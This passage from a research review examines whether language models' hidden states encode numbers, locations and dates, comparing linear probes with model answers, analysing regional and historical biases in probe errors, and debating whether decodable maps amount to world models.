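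These results come from a follow-up analysis. The planned test failed; it used ordinary digits, which the models already compared almost perfectly. A push at layer 23 may also come after the model has made the comparison, as with Modell's release dates.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of how a model uses a continuous quantity. It traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, where the model has to predict when the next word won't fit.

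The model first counts the characters in the current line. A linear probe reads this count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. The average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Removing these dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. For comparison, the researchers also removed random sets of six dimensions.

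They also changed the count directly. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 of its 50 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which didn't fit. They subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average state for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Because the replacements were averages of real states, this kind of edit is less likely than moving the state a long way in a straight line to produce a state the model never enters.

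The study then traces how the model uses the character count to decide when to break the line. Certain attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. They rotate the curves that represent the count and the width so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the heads attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single number line couldn't support this, because the product of two positions on it keeps growing, with no threshold. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain on the line.

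Near its end, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular sets of dimensions. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

No study has traced latitude or year of death through a model in this detail. Line breaks are also an easier target, since the model can compute the count from its input and a wrong count directly causes wrong predictions. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they began with only probes and patching. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. The model might not represent degrees of latitude and longitude cleanly either.

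## When a model's answers fall short of its probes

To test whether a model can use what a probe reads, researchers can also give the same items to the model and to a probe on its hidden states, then compare how often each is right. If the probe does much better, the model seems to have information that doesn't reach its answers. Yuchi and colleagues found a very large gap of this kind on their mixed-notation questions, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger.

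Their probe was a linear classifier that read the hidden state at the end of the question and predicted which number was larger. They trained it on 8,000 questions and tested it on 1,600 others. To get the models' own answers, they put one solved example before each question. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the same 8,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

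| Model | Probe | Answers | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
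| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

GPT-4.1, whose hidden states aren't public, got 94.2% right. It is a 2025 model that answers without reasoning first, so its score doesn't indicate how well current systems would do. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

### Giving the answers the same help

The probe learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while the prompt contained only one example. Llama-2, for example, always chose the number in the same position as the right answer in that example, and when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the example's two numbers, its choices swapped too. Its score of 51% is therefore almost no evidence of whether it can compare numbers. Every model improved when given up to five examples, but the small ones still did no better than guessing when the numbers were within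 about 7% of each other.

Yuchi and colleagues defend using a single example by arguing that a model should already have basic number skills whenever it reads a scientific text. That is a fair standard for judging how useful a model is, but a poor test of whether the model can access the information.

Fine-tuning gives the answers the same labels as the probe, and it cut the average gap from 39 points to 5. Most of the gap therefore goes away once both sides have the same training questions. (Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it may teach the model to compare as well as to report.)

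In a further test, they trained the model and the probe together, with

total loss = loss on the answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

The probe read a layer 90% of the way through the model, and the training also adjusted the layers before it. This raised the average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%, but half the gain comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B alone. Llama-2 answered two more of the 1,600 questions correctly, and Llama-3.1 answered ten fewer. Adding the loss of a magnitude probe instead didn't help, so an extra training signal isn't enough by itself. The result supports the view that a better internal comparison leads to better answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain because only one run per model is reported.

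### A shifted threshold

A model can also rank the options correctly and still give the wrong answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although half of the conclusions didn't follow. A linear probe was right 90% of the time, even on argument structures it wasn't trained on.

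They then compared the model's output scores for "yes" and "no". "Yes" always scored higher, but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and this required fitting only one number. Putting four worked examples in the prompt helped nearly as much. When the model could reason at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90%, the same as the probe's.

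A fair comparison should therefore include the output scores with a fitted threshold. If these scores do as well as the probe, the information reached the output. If only the probe does well, something is stopping the information from reaching the output. If neither does well, a linear probe can't recover the information.

The threshold doesn't explain every gap. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that a classifier on the hidden states ranked answers to factual questions better than any score computed from the outputs. The average relative gap across three models was 40%. Nobody has published the same check for the mixed-notation questions, where Llama-2's fixed preference for one position looks much like a shifted threshold.

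The wording of a prompt also affects answers about places. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023), the early LLaMA models gave much better coordinates for cities when the prompt used the word "geo-coordinates" than when it used "latitude and longitude". One reply about Lobito named only the country, Angola. Because a probe always returns a number, researchers have to decide how to score a model's reply when it contains no coordinates.

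This problem probably explains the strangest result in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions about relative positions, orientation and movement, with no room for reasoning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 0% to 4% right, far worse than guessing, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got up to 62%. Yet probes for position did about equally well on both. Llama most likely failed to name a valid option.

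Cacioli reports a similar failure in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 50% on questions like whether 47 or 83 is larger, and concludes that the model cannot use its number scale to answer. The prompt is a likelier explanation, because Mistral got 75% right on harder pairs like "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" and compared digits almost perfectly in the intervention test.

### Arriving late or fading early

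Yuchi and colleagues suspect that the model compares the numbers in too late a layer for the result to be useful. After computing which number is larger, the model still has to retrieve that number from earlier in the prompt and start writing it, which takes further layers. As support, they found that models with better probe scores in their first three layers also gave better answers. With only seven models, though, that correlation could simply reflect which models are better overall.

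An and colleagues found that spatial information was easiest to read in the middle or later-middle layers and hard to read by the final layers. They conclude that the models don't carry it through to the prediction. But the models only had to output an option, so the coordinates were no longer needed once an option was chosen. The probes also weren't very accurate, with an R² of at most 0.46 for positions and about zero for orientation. The models' answers about orientation were close to guessing too.

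Timing can't fully explain some wrong answers, because a model's last layer can encode the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 74% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly, compared with 2% by chance. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B contain both the correct option and the one the model is about to choose.

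*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports patching experiments on 25 tasks, including temporal and spatial ones. Moving some hidden states from written-out reasoning into a run that answered directly led to the right answer. Earlier work had found that this can succeed even when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer. One chain of reasoning offers many states to try, so some successes could be luck. Patching in states from unrelated questions would be a useful control.

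### When the probe does the work

A linear probe can easily compare two numbers, even if the model never compared them itself. If the last hidden state contains log a along one direction and log b along another, the probe can subtract one from the other and use the sign of the result to determine which number is larger.

Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence that the models compare the numbers internally. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much better on close numbers than either a comparison of two separate magnitude readings or a regression probe for log(a/b). But classifiers and regression probes are also trained differently. Classifier training concentrates on the close cases, while regression fits all the ratios, so the classifier could do better even with the same information.

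Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared its answers with those of a ridge probe on the last token, leaving whole states out of the probe's training. The model's answers ranked counties by population and unemployment at least as well as the probe did. For rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the probe did much better, and the model's answers clustered at a few values. A probe trained on only 50 labelled examples did better than the model's answers on nearly all the statistics.

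Buckmann and colleagues conclude that models "know more than they say", but a probe could predict a county's overdue mortgages even if the model has no figure for them. The model's hidden state may contain the county's wealth, region and main industries, and the probe can learn from its training labels how these relate to overdue mortgages. Regression on word vectors predicted countries' telephone codes in much the same way. Consistent with this explanation, probes trained only on other statistics did worse on average than the model's answers.

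In a test that is harder to explain away, they trained a small neural network on the true values of other statistics and the model's own answers for the target statistic. Although the training data included no true values for the target, the network's predictions beat the model's answers by 7 points of rank correlation on average. The model's answers seem to be noisy readings of information in its hidden states, and fitting many answers at once averages out some of the noise.

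Reasoning closed only part of the gap between answers and probes. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer and improved on the three county statistics where its non-reasoning counterpart did worst. A probe on the non-reasoning model still did better than QwQ-32B's answers on most statistics.

### Recall and combination

Reading one duration from a hidden state is simpler than deciding which of two is longer. Cacioli found that Llama and Mistral chose correctly 47% to 48% of the time for durations and about 50% for distances, even though their hidden states for both followed a logarithmic scale. The questions mixed units, as in "1 year" against "200 days", so the models also had to convert. Cacioli's plan called for repeating the test in a single unit, because the hidden states depend so much on the unit, but Cacioli never ran the repeat. The study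 also didn't probe for which duration was longer, so it doesn't measure a gap between probes and answers on the same task.

Villuri and colleagues measured both the probe and the model's output on a spatial task. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model has to say whether the ant ends up at a given point. The wrong points were the true endpoints of other paths, so a point alone didn't reveal whether it was correct. They scored the probe and the output by how often each ranked a true point above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. For paths of four to six moves, Qwen3-0.6B's output scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the model evidently hadn't worked out the endpoint. For two or three moves, the output scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the probe found information that hardly reached the output.

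Larger models can calculate with coordinates very accurately. In *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, February 2026), GPT-5.1 calculated distances between given coordinates with an average error of about 0.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at naming the town at given coordinates, but it scored only 23%. The benchmark allowed no tools and doesn't cover models released since then. The low score doesn't show that models' answers are less accurate than their probes, because a probe that typically misses by hundreds of kilometres couldn't pick out the right town either.

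*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) found that six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, could often give the year of an event but had trouble saying which of two events came first. Some pairs were from the same year, where knowing the year doesn't help. These are older models, and the study didn't probe their hidden states. A matching test for dates, with a probe and a question about the same pair of events, would be easy to run.

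In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a city of 1,024 places on a grid 100 km wide. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on statements of the distance and direction between pairs of places, and then on shortest routes. A probe, in this case a small neural network, could read the model's position along a route to within about 4 km on average. But when the researchers altered a step in the route, the model chose a correct next road only 6% to 15% of the time. They fitted the probe on unaltered routes, so it isn't clear whether the model still represented its position after the change.

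### Answers that beat probes

The same city provides the clearest cases in the other direction. Before the training on routes, the model stated distances between pairs it hadn't seen together with an average error of 0.11%. A linear probe on the hidden states of the two places had an R² of only 0.20 for the same quantity. The distance is

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

which grows whether the second place lies further east or further west of the first. No weighted sum of the coordinates behaves like that. A linear probe could read each place's own coordinates with an R² of at least 0.97, and a small neural network could read the distance almost perfectly from the pair. The linear probe failed because of the form of the target.

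Xia and colleagues also trained a version of the model only on questions and answers. It stated distances even more accurately, with an average error of 0.003%, but even the neural network probe recovered a place's coordinates poorly, with an R² of about 0.5. They attribute this to the training, which scored the model only on its answers and not on predicting the names in the questions, so it didn't push the names' hidden states to form a map. But they probed only the last layer at the name, so the model may hold the coordinates in an earlier layer or work out the distance at a later token.

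## Errors by region and period

An average score over a worldwide list of places mostly reflects the regions with the most places on the list. Barenholtz sorted the released places by continent, counting only those with a GloVe vector, and found 9,953 in the Americas, 9,614 in Europe, 7,104 in Asia, 3,526 in Oceania and 2,406 in Africa. If a probe with an R² of 0.88 made errors of the same size everywhere, doubling its errors in Africa would lower R² only to 0.85.

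*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark that tests models' answers to questions asking for lists of facts, draws 78% of its items from North America. The models did worst on Africa and Asia, but those continents contribute so few items that the errors hardly affect the overall score.

A breakdown needs one row per country or continent, with the number of training and test places, the median error in kilometres, and the average error with its direction. Averaging over countries instead of places gives Chad the same weight as France. Wealth results should also be counted by country, because thousands of British places share one GDP. Errors should be broken down both by the language people speak in a place and by the language of the prompt. For historical figures, each row should cover a century or a longer period.

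### A small region pulled towards the others

A region can have large errors just because the probe was trained on few examples from it. Suppose the hidden states contain a yes-or-no feature for each of three regions, all equally clear, and nothing else about location. A researcher fits a ridge probe for latitude with λ = 10, first with 10 places from the southern region in the training data and then with 1,000. The other two regions have 1,000 places each.

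| Region | True latitude | Prediction, 10 southern places | Prediction, 1,000 southern places |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| Tropics | 10 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| South | −30 | −6.0 | −29.6 |

The penalty for a large weight is the same on the southern feature as on the northern one, but a large southern weight reduces the error on only ten places, so the best fit gives that feature a smaller weight. The probe then predicts locations for southern places that are about 24 degrees, or more than 2,600 km, too far north. R² is still 0.99 if the test places have the same mix of regions. The hidden states are identical in both columns, so the bias comes entirely from the probe's training data.

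Barenholtz tested the extreme case, in which a region has no training places, by leaving out one continent at a time. Llama-2-7B's median latitude error was 34 degrees for Europe and 20 for Africa, compared with 3 for the whole list under random splits. The lower error for Africa does not mean that the model represents African locations better than European ones.

### How the standard lists could create a bias

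Gurnee and Tegmark took their world places from English Wikipedia, which leaves fewer training examples for countries that English speakers write about less. That alone could produce the pull in the table. The threshold of 5,000 page views may have the opposite effect, making the model look better on poorer countries than it would on a fair sample of their towns. A minor British railway station can pass the threshold, but in a poorer country perhaps only the larger towns do, so the places that remain are unusually famous.

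The many British railway stations are similar, easy items, which could lower Britain's average error. If the probe links the word "station" with Britain, it could also place stations in India or Japan too close to Britain.

The quota of 350 historical figures per decade makes fame uneven across periods. Recent decades have far more than 350 candidates, so only the best known are included, while ancient decades probably contribute nearly everyone in the database. A probe could therefore do better on recent people because they are more famous. The quota also leaves the distant past thinly covered. Of Barenholtz's five similarly sized groups, the earliest spans more than 2,000 years and the latest about 200.

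Newer benchmarks are skewed too. Truong and colleagues note that the database behind GPSBench favours urban areas and that their sampling favours large cities. GPSBench does not cover deserts, polar regions or open sea, and all its prompts are in English.

### Unequal maps inside the models

In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) examined both the internals and the output of GPT-2, mGPT and BLOOM. For each country, they found the neurons that best separated 100 news sentences mentioning it from 300 that didn't. They then linked countries that shared many of these neurons. Latin American, African and European countries formed fairly clear clusters. When the sentences came from English news, about half of the countries had links to real neighbours.

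When researchers machine-translated the same news, the score for linking neighbours fell by more than half for Russian, Greek and Korean in some models, but fell less for French. Tokenisation can cause part of such a gap. In a related check, the input length limit had excluded some sentences, which harmed the search for neurons, and the researchers had to use shorter ones.

Godey and colleagues broke down the errors of coordinate probes on the world list by location. For Pythia-1B, errors were smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America, and large in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but the gaps between continents didn't shrink significantly. Errors also became more unequal between countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models are more geographically biased.

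That conclusion depends on the measure. The Gini coefficient measures the differences between countries relative to the average error. If two countries' errors fall from 10 and 20 to 2 and 8, the gap narrows from 10 to 6, but the coefficient, in the form used in the study, rises from 0.33 to 0.60. The model with the smaller errors would still serve people in both countries better. The result for Oceania may also be partly an artefact, because Godey and colleagues averaged squared errors in raw degrees and the date line runs through the region.

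They also looked for causes by counting country names in a sample of Pythia's training text, where they found 15 million mentions. Errors were lower for places in countries with more mentions, but the correlation was mild, and not significant for the smallest model. A place's own population made no difference. However, they fitted every probe on the standard list, and a country that English text mentions often probably also supplies more of the probe's training places, so the correlation can't separate the effect of more mentions from the effect of more training places.

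*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted linear probes for the day, month and year in several languages. In languages with plenty of training text, models whose hidden states allowed better linear readouts did better on date arithmetic and similar tasks. The link was generally strongest for years, especially in English and Chinese. Results for months and days depended more on the month words and separators. Comparing languages also requires care with the labels. *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* points out that 11.30 am is 5.30 in the morning in Swahili, which counts from sunrise, so a probe scored against English clock time could look six hours wrong.

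### Unequal answers

A model can represent countries fairly evenly and still mention some more often than others. In Faisal and Anastasopoulos's networks, the best-connected countries for GPT-2 were Serbia, Poland and Bulgaria, but the most frequent in its generated text were the United States, Britain and China. Across the models and languages, about 11.5% of the people, places and other entities in the generated text came from the United States, and the ten most frequent countries always had a larger share than in the study's news sentences. That comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the researchers collected about 100 sentences for every country, which made their news sample more even than real news.

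Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, asked five models to rate 2,000 locations from 0.0 to 9.9. Some topics had a known answer, such as temperature or infant mortality. Others should not depend on location at all, such as the average intelligence or morality of residents. On these, ratings rose with the infant survival rate, with rank correlations of up to 0.70. Their bias score is

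B = ρ × MAD × a²

where ρ is the rank correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answered. Averaged over five sensitive topics, Gemini Pro scored 0.54 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.10.

GPT-4 Turbo's stated ratings for intelligence correlated with infant survival at only 0.22, but the correlation was 0.59 when Manvi and colleagues used the probabilities behind the ratings to compute an average rating for each place.

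Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, repeated the ratings with six current "decision models", which return a probability for each of a set of labels instead of writing text. On all five sensitive topics, all six gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality. For intelligence, three had larger bias scores than Gemini Pro, the largest being 0.84 in absolute value. GPT-6 Luna scored only 0.05 because it rated nearly every place about 5.0, but the tiny differences between its ratings still followed infant mortality. Reports should therefore give ρ and MAD separately. Much of the bias in the open decision models was already present in the general language models they were built from.

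More accurate geographic knowledge wouldn't fix this bias. Given only place names, five of the six models produced rankings of infant mortality that had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the actual rankings. These models contain good information about which places are poor, and that information also affects their ratings of the residents' intelligence. A coordinate probe could have the same error on every continent and still not detect this bias.

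Factual recall is closer to what probes measure. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on more than 17,000 English questions, generated from news sources, about events between 2015 and 2025. For 12 of 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. For events before 2023, average accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a country's GDP and 0.15 with its population. However, some countries have very few questions, with only 31 in English about the Democratic Republic of the Congo before 2023. The questions may also differ in difficulty.

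Asking in the local language changed average accuracy by less than 3 points in 10 of 16 countries. Accuracy fell sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. So the English results partly reflect what models know about a country, and poor command of its language can lower accuracy further. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that maps of models' favourable and unfavourable judgments looked much the same with English, Russian and Chinese prompts. Its authors suspect that English training text shapes the judgments in all three languages, though this similarity is weak evidence for that explanation.

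### Distant centuries and the training cutoff

Errors on dates tend to grow towards both ends of a timeline because a least-squares probe's predictions cover, on average, only a fraction R² of the true date's distance from the mean. With an R² of 0.78, the probe will typically place the death of someone who died 1,000 years before the dataset's average about 220 years too late. A plot of error by century will therefore appear to show a bias against antiquity even if the hidden states are equally informative about every period.

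Barenholtz's tests on missing periods measure the probe's median error, in years, for a period left out of its training examples. They allow a fairer comparison, at least among the three middle periods, which span similar numbers of years.

| Year of death | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1151–1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386–1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600–1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 |

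Both language models do better on more recent periods, while GloVe shows no such trend. This fits the idea that the models have richer information about recent people, but the quota may also have selected more famous people from those periods.

Models also make more errors on very recent events, because their training text stops at a cutoff date. In *TiEBe*, accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 led GPT-4o by 14 points over all events but by only 2 on those before 2023, so most of its advantage came from its later cutoff.

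Hidden states contain some information about which answers have gone out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to detect facts that had changed since a model's training. A fact can become outdated only after the training cutoff, so a probe could score well just by detecting a late year in the question. With a control for this, the probes scored 0.83 to 0.95 on six models, where 0.5 is chance. The probes also gave opposite readings for the same question in models with different cutoffs, which the year in the question can't explain. A model may therefore name a former officeholder while a probe on its hidden states flags the answer as outdated.

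### Separating the causes

At least four things could make a probe do worse on one region than another, and each has its own control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Rare names in the model's training text | Count mentions of each place, excluding namesakes, and compare regions at equal counts |
| Tokenisation | Compare names with equal numbers of tokens, or write the same names in capitals and check where scores fall most |
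| Ambiguous names | Add a neutral description such as "the town of", or remove names with other common meanings |
| Too few training places for the probe | Fit the probe on equal numbers from every region |

Rare names are a likely cause of these errors, since *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall improves with a topic's frequency as well as with model size. Testing this explanation requires the training text, which is available for Pythia but not for Llama-2. Adding the country to the name would be a poor control for ambiguity, because it gives away most of the location.

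A researcher can easily train the probe on equal numbers of places from each continent. After an 80/20 split, the world list has about 1,900 African places for fitting, so the researcher can draw 1,900 from each continent, repeat this with different draws, and see how much of the gap remains. The researcher can also replace the hidden states with artificial ones, such as the equally clear region features in the example above. If the same regions still have the largest errors, the list and the probe are enough to explain the pattern.

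Wongso and colleagues test whether errors cluster on a map by computing a clustering score, shuffling the errors among the locations, and subtracting the shuffled score. Without the subtraction, a model that is wrong almost everywhere would seem biased. On everyday photos, the errors of four open decision models were three to five times as clustered as those of a conventional image classifier, although the decision models were more accurate overall. The same correction would work for probe errors.

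### From errors to harm

Godey and colleagues infer from their probe errors that only a minority of people benefit from language models' better geographic understanding. This goes well beyond the evidence. The probes read a model's hidden states, and an error of 800 km there doesn't mean that the model's answers would name the wrong country or give bad travel advice. Users may also ask about places other than where they live, so someone in Lagos isn't necessarily affected by errors about Lagos.

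*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model tested checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. A newsroom that relied on such a model without search would probably make more mistakes about poorer countries. The number of people affected would depend on what they ask, whether the model can look things up, and whether anyone checks its answers.

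Few people ask models to rate intelligence or morality, but these ratings show that location can influence a judgment when it should not. To find out whether this harms anyone, an auditor could take a task that models perform in practice, such as screening job applications, change only each applicant's address, and count how many decisions change.

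## Whether a decodable map is a world model

People who disagree about whether Llama-2 has a world model often mean different things by the term. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term lacks a precise definition. Its meanings range from a structure that mirrors how things are arranged to one that can predict what will happen next.

### From a mirror to a simulator

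In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to the program's actions. Ha and Schmidhuber made this sense influential with *World Models* (2018). They trained a large network to model an environment, then trained a small controller that used it to choose actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) still uses the term this way. A map of the world's cities is not by itself a world model in this sense, because it doesn't predict change.

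Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, ask for much less. In their scheme, slightly simplified, a state of the world w gives rise to an input α(w), such as a text, and the network's early layers turn this into a hidden state f(α(w)). The network contains a world model if a simple function g, usually a linear one, recovers an understandable description φ(w) of that state:

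g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

The equation only has to hold approximately. For Llama-2, φ gives a place's coordinates and g is the probe, so a good probe score nearly meets the definition. Li and colleagues recognise that this definition admits trivial cases, so they add conditions. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function of the input already gives φ(w). It is "emergent" if no simple function of the output gives φ(w) either, which excludes a network trained to output coordinates, since it would have to compute them. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. They suspect that a general-purpose system can have at most "local" world models, which work only for some inputs.

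Yildirim and Paul's definition lies between these two. They define world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations", as quoted by the philosopher Iwan Williams in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Under this definition, a map has to match the world and affect what the system does, but it needn't simulate anything.

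### Ingredients and a mesh

Gurnee and Tegmark write in the abstract of their Llama-2 study that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model". In the introduction, they add that representations of space and time are not a "dynamic causal world model in their own right". They conjecture, but say they have not shown, that these ingredients belong to a larger causal model that the system uses for inference and prediction. They made a stronger claim in an earlier abstract, which referred to "literal world models". The decoding results are evidence that the language model represents space and time, but the study does not test whether it uses a causal model to make inferences and predictions.

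They also conjecture that the model stores places as blends of reference points in a mesh. If so, its map has no axes for latitude and longitude. Suppose, for latitude alone, that there is a reference point every 10 degrees and that all their directions are at right angles. A town at 43° north is then 0.7 of the 40-degree direction plus 0.3 of the 50-degree direction, and a town at 47° is 0.3 of the first plus 0.7 of the second. A probe that gives these directions weights of 40 and 50 recovers both latitudes exactly.

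Unlike separate country features, this mesh records which places are close together. The two towns' hidden states overlap, with an inner product of 0.42, even if a border runs between them. But the hidden states for towns at 5° north and 35° south both have no overlap with the first town's, so the mesh would need coarser levels to distinguish longer distances. Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to add more reference points, down to the neighbourhoods of a city. They suggest looking for these points with sparse autoencoders, and checking copies of a model saved during training to see when separate place features form a geometric arrangement.

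### Correlations and models

When the results appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted them but rejected the argument that they showed a world model, writing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Researchers had been extracting rough maps from text since at least 2009, and finding that Dallas and Austin appear in sentences about Texas doesn't require a large language model. For Marcus, a model should be usable for something else, such as navigation or answering new questions. A probe score can't meet that standard because it doesn't show that the system uses the map.

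The most useful part of the objection is a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The published plot of Llama-2's places puts several North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis suggests asking the model how far one of these cities is from a city that the probe places correctly. If the model relies on its map, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount, but Davis strongly doubts that it would be.

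The test assumes that the probe's output is the model's estimate, which it may not be. Suppose a name could belong to a town in Ohio or a town in England, and the hidden state reflects both possibilities. A probe that minimises squared error may then return a point in the ocean between the two towns. If the model then gave the correct distance, that would show only that the probe had misread the state. Davis's other complaint, that the model treats longitude as a straight scale that doesn't wrap round, also concerns the probe, because Gurnee and Tegmark trained it to predict degrees.

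Editing the hidden state is a fairer test. A researcher could shift a city's representation until the probe places it 1,000 km further east, then ask the model for the city's distance and direction from five other cities. If the model uses a map, the five answers should change by different amounts, all consistent with a single new location. A model that stored separate facts would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Researchers' interventions on places and dates have mostly changed one kind of answer at a time.

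Marcus also argues that a system that makes such odd mistakes has only correlations. This is the weaker part of his case, because a system can have a good map and still get lost, as one of the taxi models below does. Training on text also doesn't rule out inference about new cases. Xia and colleagues trained a model on text about an invented city, and it made such inferences. But the text was artificial and full of stated distances, so the result shows that such inference is possible, not whether Llama-2 does it.

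### Word associations and replies

Barenholtz's narrower objection is that accurate decoding can't distinguish a representation of the world from fixed word associations, because static word vectors support much of the same decoding. Averages of these vectors also separated sentences describing pain from matched controls, with scores of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. They scored about as well at telling apart twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them. Few people would say that a table of word vectors represents pain, so success on such a test can't be enough to show that a model does.

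Barenholtz explicitly does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. Llama-2's advantage might come from richer associations or from something different in kind, and the comparison can't fully distinguish these explanations.

Li and colleagues raise the same problem through their "learned" condition. They say more work is needed before anyone calls Llama-2's map learned, because co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear model of geography. Whether the map is learned depends largely on what counts as the input. Llama-2's input is the prompt, and its starting vectors for the words "Los Angeles" predict latitude much less accurately than its later layers do. The co-occurrence counts are a property of the training text, and if regularities in that text disqualified a map, a network could never learn one from reading.

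The first reply to Barenholtz is that people write about places in patterns that follow geography, so a network may acquire a map by absorbing those patterns. The Fourier theory supports part of this, since co-occurrence that depends only on distance is enough to produce readable coordinates. But Williams warns that hidden states may match the world only because they match something else, and the obvious candidate here is the pattern of words.

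Places where the words and the geography disagree could show which of the two Llama-2's hidden states reflect. Réunion is a French island in the Indian Ocean, and texts about it mention French ministries, parties and schools. If the hidden states reflect the words, the probe should place Réunion's towns too close to France. The probe's training data would need plenty of similar places, or the probe would learn to link French vocabulary with France. Barenholtz recommends tests of this kind. Word vectors are known to fail some of them, for instance by putting Mexican cities too close to Spanish ones.

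A second reply is that two results can have the same cause without both being superficial. Word vectors and Llama-2 may have absorbed the same patterns, but only Llama-2 computes with them. The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that relations between vectors represent relations between things only if some operation acts on those relations. Attention heads have such an operation because they compare vectors by taking inner products. The same geometry could therefore serve as a map in Llama-2 but not in GloVe. I find no fault in the logic of this reply, but it depends entirely on evidence that the model uses the geometry, and there is little such evidence for places.

 

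The third reply is that Llama-2 orders places within countries better than any static vectors do, and most of that order remains after removing whatever GloVe predicts. A map would explain this, but so would finer associations, because two trillion tokens of text contain a great deal about which towns share a river or a county. Pythia's training text is public, so a researcher could use it to compute co-occurrence statistics for each correctly identified place. If these statistics ordered towns as well as Pythia's hidden states do, they would be enough to explain the gap between the model and static vectors.

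There is some evidence that next-word training can teach a model more than simple co-occurrence. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children. They gave each word one token for scene descriptions and a separate one for speech. A "book" in the scene made a spoken "book" easier to predict, and co-occurrence didn't fully explain the effect. The study isn't about geography, but it gives some reason not to assume that Llama-2's advantage is purely statistical.

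### Information, use and error

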